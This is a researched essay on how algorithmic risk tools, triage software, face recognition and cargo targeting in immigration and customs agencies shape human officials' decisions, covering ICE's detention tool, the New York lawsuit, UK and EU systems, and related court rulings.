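The share of people whom the New York office detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015. The missing option accounts for only part of this increase. Outright releases also fell, from 26 to 6 percent of cases, even though the tool could still recommend release. Koulish and Evans report that the same update made a recent date of entry the main determinant of flight risk and raised the risk level for crimes such as drug possession. The administration had also just told ICE to focus on "felons, not families", which changed whom it arrested, and the number of New York cases fell by half.

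These other changes can explain a fall in the number of bonds, but hardly why an office that had set bond for one person in seven in 2014 found only one person in 1,524 suitable for bond in 2016. Either the staff stopped considering an option they no longer saw on the screen, or they took its removal as an instruction.

ICE did not publicly describe the change as a decision about bond. A spokesperson told Vice that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. In New York, it had made none since February 2015.

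### Removing release

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" as well. The tool could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and ICE also changed it to refer two-thirds fewer cases. It began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman estimated the effect using regression discontinuity in time, a method that compares decisions just before a sudden change with decisions just after it. People whom ICE arrested in the first days of June should resemble those it arrested a week later, so if the release rate drops abruptly on the day of the software update rather than gradually over the year, the update is the likely cause. Hausman found that the update halved the chance of release, with or without bond.

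After June, officers went on following the tool's recommendations almost as much as before, even though it now gave nearly everybody the same recommendation and so provided very little information about any one person. If officers had been using it as a source of information, they should have relied on it less. When they did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

This is why Hausman calls the tool's new settings a policy. ICE decided to detain more people and carried out the decision by editing a lookup table in a program. A written order to the same effect would have been easier to notice and to challenge, because the law still required officers to consider each person individually. Federal agencies must also explain policy changes and often have to let the public comment on new rules. The public learned of this edit when Reuters reported it in 2018.

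ICE changed the flight-risk scores and the recommendations at the same time in the June update, so Hausman could not determine how much each contributed to the drop in releases. The data also contain no demographic information, so he could not determine whether the update affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. His method also attributes to the software the effects of anything else that began on the same day. If headquarters sent field offices a message explaining the new version, the drop in releases includes the effect of that message.

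Cutting referrals may have mattered as much as removing the word "release". In New York, the tool recommended release in only 664 cases between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, but the office released 2,227 people, so at least 70 percent of those releases followed some other recommendation. Since officers rarely overrode a recommendation to detain, many of these cases had probably been referred to a supervisor, and the new version made far fewer such referrals nationally.

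### Deference to a tool or to superiors

Unlike the Kentucky judges in Albright's bail study, ICE officers answer to supervisors, who answer to headquarters. Hausman acknowledges that this hierarchy may have given the tool's recommendations extra weight. An officer who sees "detain" on nearly every form may trust the algorithm, or may have inferred that management wants people detained.

The New York figures help to tell these apart because they cover people the tool rated as a low risk of both flight and danger. The table combines the annual and period totals in Hausman's declaration to split 2017 at the date of the software change.

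| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Office released or set bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 85 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 215 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 30 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 32 | 79% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0 | 12 | 96% |

In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of these 155 people, but the New York office detained at least 116 of the 148. So more than half of the increase in detention between 2016 and the later period happened before ICE changed the software. Hausman's declaration attributes the change in the office's final decisions to the change in the tool's recommendations, but for this group that explains at most part of the increase.

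The new president, Donald Trump, issued an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and in February the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans found that New York supervisors' override rate for people who posed a low risk to public safety rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May. The rate fell quickly when the new version of the tool arrived in June, because there were no longer any release recommendations to override.

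In other cases, the tool made no recommendation and referred the person to a supervisor. It did this for 206 of 233 low-risk New Yorkers in 2018 and the first nine months of 2019. The office released or set bond for only eight of the 233, so supervisors must have detained at least 198 of the 206. These supervisors had no recommendation to defer to and had full legal power to release people whom the form described as low risk, but their superiors had made their wishes clear.

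In New York the pressure to detain came largely through the hierarchy, but the software also mattered. Hausman's national study found a sudden drop in releases on the date of the update, which a gradual hardening of attitudes would not produce, and detention of low-risk people in New York rose further after June, from 79 percent to 96 percent. The update also changed which decisions had to be justified. Until June, a supervisor usually had to justify detaining a low-risk person, because it meant departing from a recommendation. Afterwards, detention in these cases needed no such justification, and an officer had to justify releasing somebody against a recommendation to detain.

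Koulish and Evans later concluded, in *Punishing with Impunity* (2022), that officers' punitive use of detention had defeated attempts at reform from the top. Hausman's result seems to show the opposite, since headquarters used a tool to change its officers' behaviour. They can both be right if a default works mainly when it pushes officials towards decisions that they or their immediate superiors already favour. The Obama administration's version recommended release to a reluctant workforce, which rejected most of those recommendations and got the tool rewritten. The Trump administration's version recommended detention and met almost no resistance. One agency's history is weak evidence for a general rule, and the two versions differed in more than what they recommended, but the history suggests that software is much more effective at removing leniency from an agency like ICE than at introducing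 it.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE over what they called its no-release policy. They had obtained the New York data by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. ICE denied having such a policy and did not argue that one would be lawful, so the case depended on whether the policy existed.

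In ICE's defence, its lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, which left decision-making authority "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". They noted that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, swore that the office reviewed every person individually. He said it released few people because most of those it arrested had a conviction or a pending criminal charge (2,108 of 2,477 in the 2019 fiscal year).

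Hellerstein rejected these arguments on 31 March 2020. More referrals and more overrides showed that humans were involved, but did not explain why releases had collapsed. The proportion of people with criminal records could have explained it only if it had risen sharply in about 2017, and ICE did not claim that it had. Although nobody had produced a document containing the policy, Hellerstein found that it very likely existed, because ICE's own figures showed its effects.

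The pattern across thousands of decisions was enough to reveal a blanket policy, even though humans had formally made each one. The judge did not have to determine whether a program, a supervisor or the head of the office had decided any particular case. This is a useful precedent for anyone trying to establish who really holds authority, but it depends on getting the data, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had to go to court to obtain.

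Changing the outcomes was much harder. Hellerstein ordered the New York office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017, the day after the software change. But as the table shows, the office had already been detaining most low-risk people for months by then, and bond had almost disappeared two years earlier, so returning to the practices used just before that date would have restored little.

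The parties settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, to take disabilities and other vulnerabilities into account, and to consider what a person could afford when setting a bond. It also had to train its officers and have them document their assessment of each individual. In principle, an officer would now have paperwork to complete whether the result was detention or release.

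The settlement made no visible difference. Between June 2017 and September 2019, the office released just under 2 percent of people and set bond for 0.1 percent, Newsday reported. Between March 2022 and February 2025, it released 0.8 percent and set bond for another 0.4 percent. A motion filed by the plaintiffs' lawyers in March 2025, as recorded in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025. On 7 August 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and had made no meaningful changes.

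Most of those three years fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the president under whom ICE removed the release option. ICE may have arrested a different mix of people in those years, and if officers never completed the documentation properly, the failure is little evidence of whether documentation can work. But the practice continued through a change of government, an injunction and a settlement, so it looks more like an office's established policy than the product of a default setting alone. The software seems to have made that policy easier to carry out for a time.

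Hellerstein ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended monitoring of the settlement by one day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. One of those lawyers, Anne Venhuizen, told City Limits it was unclear what compliance would look like. A court can order an official to think about each case, but it has trouble verifying that the official has done so.

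### The Home Office's IPIC and EMRT

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to select people for enforcement action and recommend what to do. Caseworkers have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but don't have to give reasons for accepting one. A rejection can also be edited for longer than an acceptance. Privacy International, a London campaign group, has criticised both features.

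As at ICE, the writing requirement adds effort to one of two choices. The editing period has a different effect, because it gives a caseworker or manager longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. If the recommendation was to take action against somebody, a mistaken decision not to act can therefore still be corrected when a mistaken decision to act would already be fixed.

Asking caseworkers to explain only their rejections is reasonable, because those explanations show the people who maintain the tool where it goes wrong, while thousands of notes reading "I agree" would teach them little. But the record of an acceptance does not show whether the caseworker studied the file or just clicked, so managers who review the records will find arguments to criticise only in the rejections.

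The Home Office's other tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), is used for people GPS-tagged on immigration bail. It automatically calculates a harm score and uses it to set how long the tagging should last. Because the default is a length of time, a caseworker who disagrees has to say how much shorter or longer it should be, which is harder than choosing between two options. The scoring rules matter as much as they did at ICE. If the designers moved an offence into a higher band, they would lengthen the proposed tagging of people convicted of it before a caseworker reviewed any individual case.

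The Home Office replies that the tools only recommend, and that it sets no targets for how many recommendations caseworkers accept. The first point, which ICE also made in New York, describes formal authority. The second matters more, because a target would put direct pressure on caseworkers, but the extra effort of disagreeing influences them even without a target. In August 2025 Privacy International complained about both tools to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, including the rules on meaningful human involvement in automated decisions.

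The American evidence is a reason not to assume that the design of the British screens determines how often caseworkers accept IPIC's recommendations. ICE officers wrote justifications in large numbers when they wanted to detain people, and British caseworkers may be just as willing to explain themselves when they think IPIC is wrong. The Home Office could test this by requiring a random half of its caseworkers to give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for rejecting them. If that group rejected noticeably more recommendations, the difference would show how often caseworkers had accepted one because only rejecting it required a reason.

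## Triage, alerts and identity matches at the border and in policing

Home Office caseworkers can reject IPIC's recommendation about a person, but IPIC also helps choose which people they consider. Triage means sorting cases so that officials examine some closely and others little or not at all. It can settle outcomes before any official decides, because officials cannot override results they never see. Political scientists call this kind of power agenda-setting.

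Suppose an immigration office receives 10,000 applications and should refuse 300 of them. A tool flags 500 for officers to examine, including 200 of those 300, and the office automatically approves the other 9,500. The officers judge every flagged case correctly, refusing 200 and clearing 300. They had no chance to stop the other 100 applications that should have been refused, even though overriding the tool in 60 percent of the cases they saw looks like vigorous human control.

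Now suppose the designers lower the threshold, so that the tool flags 1,000 applications, including 250 bad ones. The officers refuse 50 more people, although neither the law nor their own standards have changed.

Mistakes among the unseen cases are also hard to correct. The designers can learn from the officers' decisions which flags were wrong, but they can't learn which of the 9,500 approvals were wrong unless officers also examine a random sample of unflagged applications. About one in 95 of these is bad, so examining 500 would turn up about five. It would also double the officers' workload, which an overworked office will be tempted to avoid.

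In this example, any harm from the tool's misses falls on the public, because the unseen applicants get what they asked for. In a queue for public housing, the harm falls on the unseen applicants, who get nothing and may not even have a refusal to appeal.

### Multi-stage profiling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identify five complications in applying this rule to multi-stage profiling, where several automated and human steps together produce an outcome. The immigration office illustrates all five complications.

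The office can truthfully say that its officers examine applications carefully, even though 9,500 people receive a wholly automated result. It is unclear whether the decision takes place when the tool flags an application or when an officer signs the refusal. It is also unclear whether an effect counts as significant for everyone the process could have harmed or only for the people it did harm. An early automated step can rule out a later result whatever the officers think, as it did for the 100 bad applications. A law that focuses on the final step may miss the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this last problem was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees.

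Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find a clear, fair and consistent interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on people to help detect welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that submitting a risk report had a significant but not a legal effect on the person. It did not say whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22.

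Article 22 fits triage awkwardly for another reason. The 9,500 people whom the office approved automatically have no cause to complain. Anyone with a grievance is among the 500 the tool flagged, and an officer decided each of those cases.

### When a ranking settles outcomes

Triage can leave every decision with officials. If officers will eventually examine all 10,000 applications with equal care, the ranking affects only how long people wait. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically how the ranking's effect changes as resources become scarce.

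In Moon and Guha's model, an agency sorts people into ranked categories and serves the highest category first, then the next, until its resources run out. They call the category where this happens the cutoff category. Everyone above it is certain to get something, people in it have an equal chance of getting what remains, and everyone below it has no chance. Adding one person to a higher category lowers the chance of each person in the cutoff category by 1/n, where n is the number of people in the cutoff category.

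Officers' time can be the scarce resource. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants come from country A and half from country B, and the tool puts 200 people in its top category, 180 of them from A. Officers examine those 200 first and then pick from the rest at random.

| Applications officers can examine | Examined from A | Examined from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6% | 0.4% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1.3 |
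| 5,000 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Every row uses the same tool and ranking. With few officers, applicants from A are nine times as likely to face an examination, and with enough officers the difference disappears. Moon and Guha prove that under this kind of ranking, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if nobody discriminates within a category. The difference here never exceeds 3.2 percentage points, so an agency could make the disparity look trivial by reporting only that figure.

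Moon and Guha write mostly about benefits such as housing, where being selected helps a person. In enforcement, being selected is usually unwelcome, but the arithmetic is the same. They also analyse an alternative that gives every category a fixed share of the resources, so that everyone has some chance of being selected. An office that kept 50 of its 500 examinations for randomly chosen unflagged files would be doing this, and would also learn something about what the tool misses.

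A minister who cuts the number of officers can therefore give authority to a ranking tool without changing the tool. A deadline can have the same effect if applications that officers have not reached by then are approved automatically.

Even when officials see every case, triage can influence how closely they examine each one. The Home Office once used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave higher-risk applicants more scrutiny. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) recounts that the practice remained unknown until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the law firm Foxglove challenged it. Suppose 10 percent of applicants from each of two countries should be refused, and a careful review catches 90 percent of those cases while a quick one catches 30 percent. If applicants from the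 first country get careful reviews and those from the second get quick ones, the refusal rates will be 9 percent and 3 percent. Anyone who used those rates to update the risk levels would wrongly conclude that the tool had been right to rate the first country as higher risk.

### Surveillance towers

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses autonomous towers to detect people who might otherwise cross parts of the US border unobserved. Anduril, the defence company that makes the towers, announced its 300th in September 2024. The towers' sensors pick up people, animals and vehicles, and the AI classifies each object as a human or something with a similar shape. CBP agents then look at the image and decide whether to respond.

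Earlier systems also tried to direct human attention automatically. For more than 20 years, ground sensors were supposed to turn cameras towards movement, but "the technology never seemed to work", Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Markup (*The Future of Border Patrol*, 2024). Relying on people to watch the footage has not worked well either. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras and invited the public to monitor them online, but visits to the website fell steadily, according to Defense One (2026).

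The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP and ICE, says people make the decisions when it uses the towers. In *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024), the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, wrote that agents review every image alert, so the AI is not a principal basis for any decision that affects someone's rights. He would have reconsidered that assessment if alerts sent agents out without human review, or if the software predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group.

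Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where CBP sends armed officers. Hysen's argument addresses false alarms well, since an agent who sees a deer in the picture can ignore it. It does not address missed detections, in which the software mistakes a person for a deer and the tower sends no alert for an agent to review. Anduril (2024) says it designed the towers to present operators with "decision points, not noise", and the software's settings determine what counts as noise.

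But Froude goes too far in calling agents entirely dependent on the towers. Someone a tower misses might well have crossed unseen without it. The towers take a choice away from agents mainly if CBP patrols an area less because it trusts a tower to detect crossings there. In that case, the people who chose the tower's location and settings have also helped decide where agents patrol less.

Defense One reports that the towers have produced mixed results, partly because DHS staffing has not kept up with them. In July 2025, Congress provided another $2.7 billion for border surveillance technology. If alerts come to outnumber the agents who can respond, someone will have to rank them, which will create the same problem as Moon and Guha's queue.

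### ELITE

ICE uses a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), supplied by the software company Palantir, to find people it may want to deport. According to DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads, decide which to pursue and share those with other offices. DHS says that the AI only extracts and standardises addresses, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation by officers.

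An ICE officer described ELITE more broadly under oath in *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, an Oregon case about warrantless arrests. The officer compared it to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, testimony established that this could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and could include people who had since become citizens. Officers also testified that ELITE's leads were generally not accurate. Internal ICE material obtained by 404 Media (*‘ELITE’*) shows that the tool also provides a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address.

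Both descriptions can be true, because the inventory covers AI and extracting addresses may be the only part of ELITE that uses it. The map may not use AI, yet it is the part that could direct officers to a particular street.

A map of doubtful addresses can help officers choose where to make arrests even when it is unreliable about any one person. Suppose the map shows 40 people at an apartment complex, each with a 30 percent chance of living there. Officers can expect to find about 12 of them and, if the errors are unrelated, are almost certain to find at least one. But about 28 of the addresses would be wrong, and officers would also meet neighbours who were never on the map. An officer who reviews the leads one by one might reject all 40 as too weak, while an officer looking for a promising location might choose the complex because of them.

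The Oregon arrests took place in Woodburn in October 2025. The Portland field office had sent a team to an apartment complex based on what witnesses called intelligence. One officer described the site as "target rich" because several vehicles had owners with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Officers read out licence plates at random for a colleague to check against a database. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. An agent testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

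The review that DHS describes seems to have failed here. Officers were supposed to validate a lead before acting on it, but in Woodburn they picked the place first and then looked for a reason to stop someone. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in Oregon not to arrest anyone without a warrant unless that person was likely to escape (NHPR, *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape*, 2026). The government argued that a January memo had solved the problem by telling officers to assess and document the likelihood of escape in each case. The judge was not convinced that officers were following the memo.

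It is harder to say how much ELITE influenced the raids. Biometric Update's *Data, quotas, and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement* presents them as the result of an enforcement system built around probability, but Kasubhai found that officers chose Woodburn and similar towns because many farm workers lived there, which ICE could have learned without software. A team that needed eight arrests a day might have gone to the same car park without a map. Measuring ELITE's influence would require comparing the places ICE raided with those it would have raided without the tool, and the public record does not allow this. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) notes that the record lacks even basic information about the tool's data sources, its accuracy and how ICE trains officers to use it.

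### Mobile Fortify

One of the people arrested in Woodburn was M-J-M-A-, a farm worker with a valid visitor visa who was seeking asylum. She declined to answer questions, so an officer photographed her with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints. The app returned the name of someone who looked similar, and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different name. Both were wrong, and the agents released her the next day.

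ICE has used the app since May 2025. The app sends each image to CBP, whose software compares it with government records and returns "possible matches" and biographical details, according to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*. ICE does not own the matching software and did not test it. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS listed the app as deployed, but its testing, impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process were still "in progress". FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* that DHS generally filled in such gaps for its high-impact tools in July, months after a government deadline.

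The officer has to decide what a possible match proves. A DHS directive of September 2023 prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action. But ICE has reportedly treated results from a face recognition app as a "definitive" determination of immigration status (Hendrix, 2026, *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*). Biometric Update reports that ICE told lawmakers its officers may disregard a birth certificate if the app indicates the person is not a citizen.

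If officers follow that policy, they use the app to decide more than its designers intended. A match shows that a face resembles a photograph in a file. Whether the person may be in the country depends on whether the file belongs to them and is up to date. Someone who has become a citizen since the government took the photograph could be matched correctly and still be in the country lawfully. In such a case, real authority would lie partly with whoever keeps the records and partly with the ICE managers who told officers to trust them.

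DHS denies that Mobile Fortify violates constitutional rights or compromises privacy. It says the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article drawing on the Guardian. Both precautions would reduce false matches. If photographs of two different people had a one in 10 million chance of passing the threshold, a search of 200 million photographs, the number 404 Media has reported for the app, would return about 20 false matches on average. A search of 2 million would return at least one false match about 18 percent of the time. But a higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, so DHS has to balance the two errors. An ICE officer testified that he could not give the app's success rate.

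Illinois and Chicago allege in a complaint that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. At that scale, even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 100 mistakes. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that ICE also wants to give its face recognition technology to thousands of police officers.

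In M-J-M-A-'s case, though, the app probably did not cause the arrest, since agents had already stopped her and the officer doubted the first result. But agents did not release her on the spot after the app gave two contradictory results. If officers hold both the people the app matches and those it fails to identify, the app has little influence on who goes free, which depends mainly on whom officers stop.

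### The Hurricane Score

ICE built the Hurricane Score, a more conventional prediction tool, to estimate which people in its Alternatives to Detention programme were likely to abscond. DHS described its use as ordinary case review with no triage. Participants live in the community and check in with ICE, some through SmartLINK, a phone app that can match their faces and track their location. Nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in the programme in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

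ICE introduced the score in 2019 and trained the model on closed cases. Its inputs included a participant's violations, how long they had been in the programme and whether they had a travel document. It rated risk from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. DHS's *Hurricane Score* says officers reviewed each case periodically and could consider the number, along with many other factors, when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision. Participants had no way to appeal. DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements if officers relied on it too heavily.

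If officers did review every case, the score did not determine which cases they saw. It could still have influenced how they judged each one, especially since DHS promoted it as a way to evaluate a lot of case information quickly.

The score could also have been self-reinforcing. Suppose two people each forget 2 percent of their check-ins, but ICE requires one to check in daily and the other monthly. Over a year, the first will miss about seven check-ins and the second will probably miss none. If missed check-ins counted as violations, the first person would look far riskier at the next review, although the two are equally reliable. If an officer then tightened that person's supervision, the problem would get worse. Counting the share of check-ins missed, rather than the number, would avoid this, and ICE may have done so.

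Hysen's team found in 2024 that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. The team then compared scores with what participants had done, and found no meaningful variation in accuracy by age, gender or country of origin. The comparison is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how often officers changed someone's supervision because of the score. DHS's inventory update of July 2026 listed the tool as retired. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, speculated to FedScoop that the tool probably had not helped ICE as the agency intended.

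### ETIAS and Canadian visas

The public learned how ICE uses ELITE largely through leaks and a lawsuit. The European Union, by contrast, passed a regulation in 2018 that set out who does what in ETIAS, its travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. In 2025 it scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026. ETIAS divides each application among up to three decision-makers.

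A computer checks the application against security and immigration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, it grants the authorisation without an official looking at the case. If something does match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, checks whether the match concerns this applicant. If it does, or if doubt remains, a national unit in one of the member states decides whether to grant the authorisation. The regulation forbids the national unit from refusing anyone automatically because of a risk indicator, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.

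Member states therefore keep the formal authority to refuse, but the central unit has considerable influence over which applicants they consider. It sets the risk indicators after consulting a board that includes the member states. The indicators can combine traits such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation. A national official who thinks an indicator is unfair can clear the people it flags, one at a time, but cannot stop it from flagging more. When the computer approves an application, the official cannot examine it first.

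Canada's immigration department adopted a similar division for visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India and extended the system in 2022 to all online applications from outside Canada. Software sorted the applications into tiers. It automatically found applicants in the most routine tier eligible, and an officer then checked only for grounds of exclusion, such as a criminal record. Officers assessed all other applications in full. The software could not refuse an application or recommend refusal.

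Both schemes automate approval and leave refusal to people, which protects applicants from the worst kind of automated mistake. But the arrival of a file still tells an officer something about the applicant. In the immigration office with 10,000 applications, only 3 percent of applicants deserve refusal, but 40 percent of those who reach an officer do. An officer who knows this has good reason to be suspicious, even if the software recommends nothing. The officer may then count the same fact twice. If the software held back a file partly because of the applicant's occupation, and the officer treats that occupation as a further reason for doubt, the occupation will carry more weight than anyone intended.

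Canadian law gives applicants little help with this. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been denied a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, a separate program that displays application data to officers. The Federal Court held that any use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision.

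## Cargo inspection, supply allocation and local offices

Customs software sorts goods much as ETIAS sorts travellers. Most go through without an official looking at them, and a few go to an officer. But a shipment doesn't require an individual hearing, so governments have been fairly open about letting a central office tell a port what to inspect. Some have also put in writing when the port may refuse.

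### From declaration to inspection

Cargo targeting begins before the goods arrive, when a carrier or importer files data on their sender, contents and destination. Software checks the data against rules that describe known risk patterns, or runs it through a statistical model built from earlier inspections. A central or regional office uses the results to list the consignments to inspect. Officers at the port examine them and report what they found, and analysts use the reports to revise the rules.

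Dutch customs handles over 700 million declarations a year, according to *Customs*, a page in the government's Algorithm Register. The page lists separate selection algorithms for fireworks, stolen vehicles, cultural goods and dozens of other risks. At that volume, an officer will probably never see a consignment that no algorithm selects.

A port can depart from the central selection by inspecting extra goods or by not inspecting a selected consignment. It can also inspect the consignment only briefly and record that nothing was wrong, which won't appear in the statistics as a refusal.

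*Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police* (Lenjou, 2025) draws on three months of fieldwork with more than 70 Belgian customs officers and on interviews with 39 people in and around customs. Before the service adopted data-based risk management, one frontline officer chose the goods, decided when and where to inspect them, and did the inspection. Now a department in Brussels writes the risk profiles, a regional team refines the selections, a control room schedules the inspections, and someone else opens the container. Control room staff usually avoid looking at why the goods were selected. A regional director said officers may not inspect goods they find suspicious unless the inspection is on their schedule.

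Some officers resent this, but several pointed out an advantage. A drug gang gains little by bribing an officer who, as one put it, "performs what the computer says", and would have to corrupt the whole chain. The same officer said selection was the part of the service most exposed to corruption. Whom a smuggler would bribe is a fair guide to who has real authority, and by that test authority has moved from the officers on the dock to the people who choose what goes on the list.

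Regional teams retain some authority because they can still use local knowledge to adjust the selections made centrally in Brussels. Frontline officers can influence future selections mainly through the feedback they send, but this process works badly. Central staff complained that the reports had too little detail to show whether a profile was any good. Officers replied that nobody told them why goods had been selected, and that the time they had for each inspection included driving there and finding the goods. Lenjou's interviews document how officers experience the change, but they do not measure the system's influence, because they cannot show how many containers Belgium now inspects that its officers would have ignored, or how many it ignores that they would have inspected.

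### American Trade Alerts

A 2016 US law, *Commercial risk assessment targeting and trade alerts* in the U.S. Code, regulates what happens when a port disagrees with headquarters. Under this law, the National Targeting Center, a unit of Customs and Border Protection, develops methods for assessing the risk that cargo violates customs or trade law. Its executive director may then issue a Trade Alert to direct port directors to inspect, examine or test specific merchandise.

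A port director may decline only after finding that port security interests justify doing so. The director must then notify the head of the agency's Office of Field Operations within 48 hours and give reasons. That official compiles all the refusals into an annual summary, which goes to Congress by the end of December.

The law therefore keeps local override but limits the grounds for it to security at the port, which the director knows about. A director cannot refuse because the alert seems to rest on bad data, or because they have known the importer for 20 years and trust the company. This division is sensible if headquarters knows more about the cargo, since it can compare shipments across every port while the director sees only one. It is a poor division if the targeting is weak, because the staff who open the boxes are the first to find out, and the director cannot refuse on the basis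 of what they find.

However, the limit still leaves the director room to decline alerts. The section does not define "port security interests", so a director with too few inspectors could argue that testing a shipment of mislabelled honey would leave nobody to look for weapons. The director also needs no permission to decline. The 48 hours run from that decision, and if the goods leave the port before headquarters learns of it, headquarters can no longer have them examined there. The section also sets no deadline for carrying out an alert, so a director who does not act on one has arguably not declined it.

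The annual summary gives Congress more information about the alerts than the public ever had about ICE's detention tool. But it counts only refusals, and a director cannot lawfully refuse an alert just because they think it is pointless. The summary therefore cannot show how much the alerts change what ports inspect.

Private companies can also influence where inspectors look, although they have no authority over them. The Targeting Center must pass on allegations from interested parties about certain kinds of trade violation, and tell those parties about any resulting civil or criminal action. An American manufacturer can, for example, report a foreign rival it suspects of evading duties.

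### Refusals that broke the rules

A limit on the grounds for refusal only works if ports observe it, and some British ports did not. *An inspection of Border Force's fast parcels operations* (Neal, 2024) describes how the agency that polices the British border looked for drugs, weapons and counterfeit goods in express parcels in mid-2023. David Neal was then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration.

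A national targeting team matched parcel data against risk profiles. Its analysts had about three minutes to review each consignment, and they sent the ones they chose to the ports as targets in categories such as A, B and C. Under the agency's operating mandate, in effect its orders from ministers, local managers could skip a category C target only if they lacked the staff or had higher priorities. Some managers skipped these targets because they thought the targets were poor. A senior leader told the inspectors that this should not happen, but another internal document seemed to leave category C entirely to local discretion.

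The managers had some reason for their low opinion. Officers said that analysts pasted the same justification into one target after another, including the same spelling mistakes. One targeting manager admitted the problem and was trying to fix it, but said that when analysts wrote more, frontline staff accused the analysts of telling people how to do their jobs.

However, Neal found that most seizures from targeted parcels came from category C. That could simply be because category C had so many targets, about 83,000 in a year by one manager's count. The seizure rates that would settle this are blacked out in the published report.

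Even those rates might mislead, because officers searched category C parcels less thoroughly. They checked everything in A and B parcels but told inspectors that they only glanced at C parcels and moved on if nothing looked wrong. Uneven scrutiny can distort the recorded results, as with the Home Office's visa streaming tool. Here the results would seem to confirm the managers' low opinion, and the analysts might drop a profile that was working.

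Local managers thus kept authority in practice that the rules had taken from them, partly because feedback was recorded in a spreadsheet that only one person could edit at a time, and often arrived late. Staff shortages also made permitted refusals hard to tell from forbidden ones. Officers trained for passport control estimated that they spent up to 30 percent of their summer hours on that work, so a manager who disliked a target could usually have said truthfully that nobody was available to open it.

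### The European Union's comply-or-explain rule

The EU has one customs law, but 27 national services enforce it. Goods cleared by customs in one member state can move freely to the rest, so dishonest importers can choose the port with the weakest checks. The European Commission's *Revised legislative financial statement* (2026) cites a warning from the European Court of Auditors that traders could do this. Local discretion is harder to defend in customs than in a school or a welfare office, because a lax port affects people in countries whose voters have no say over it.

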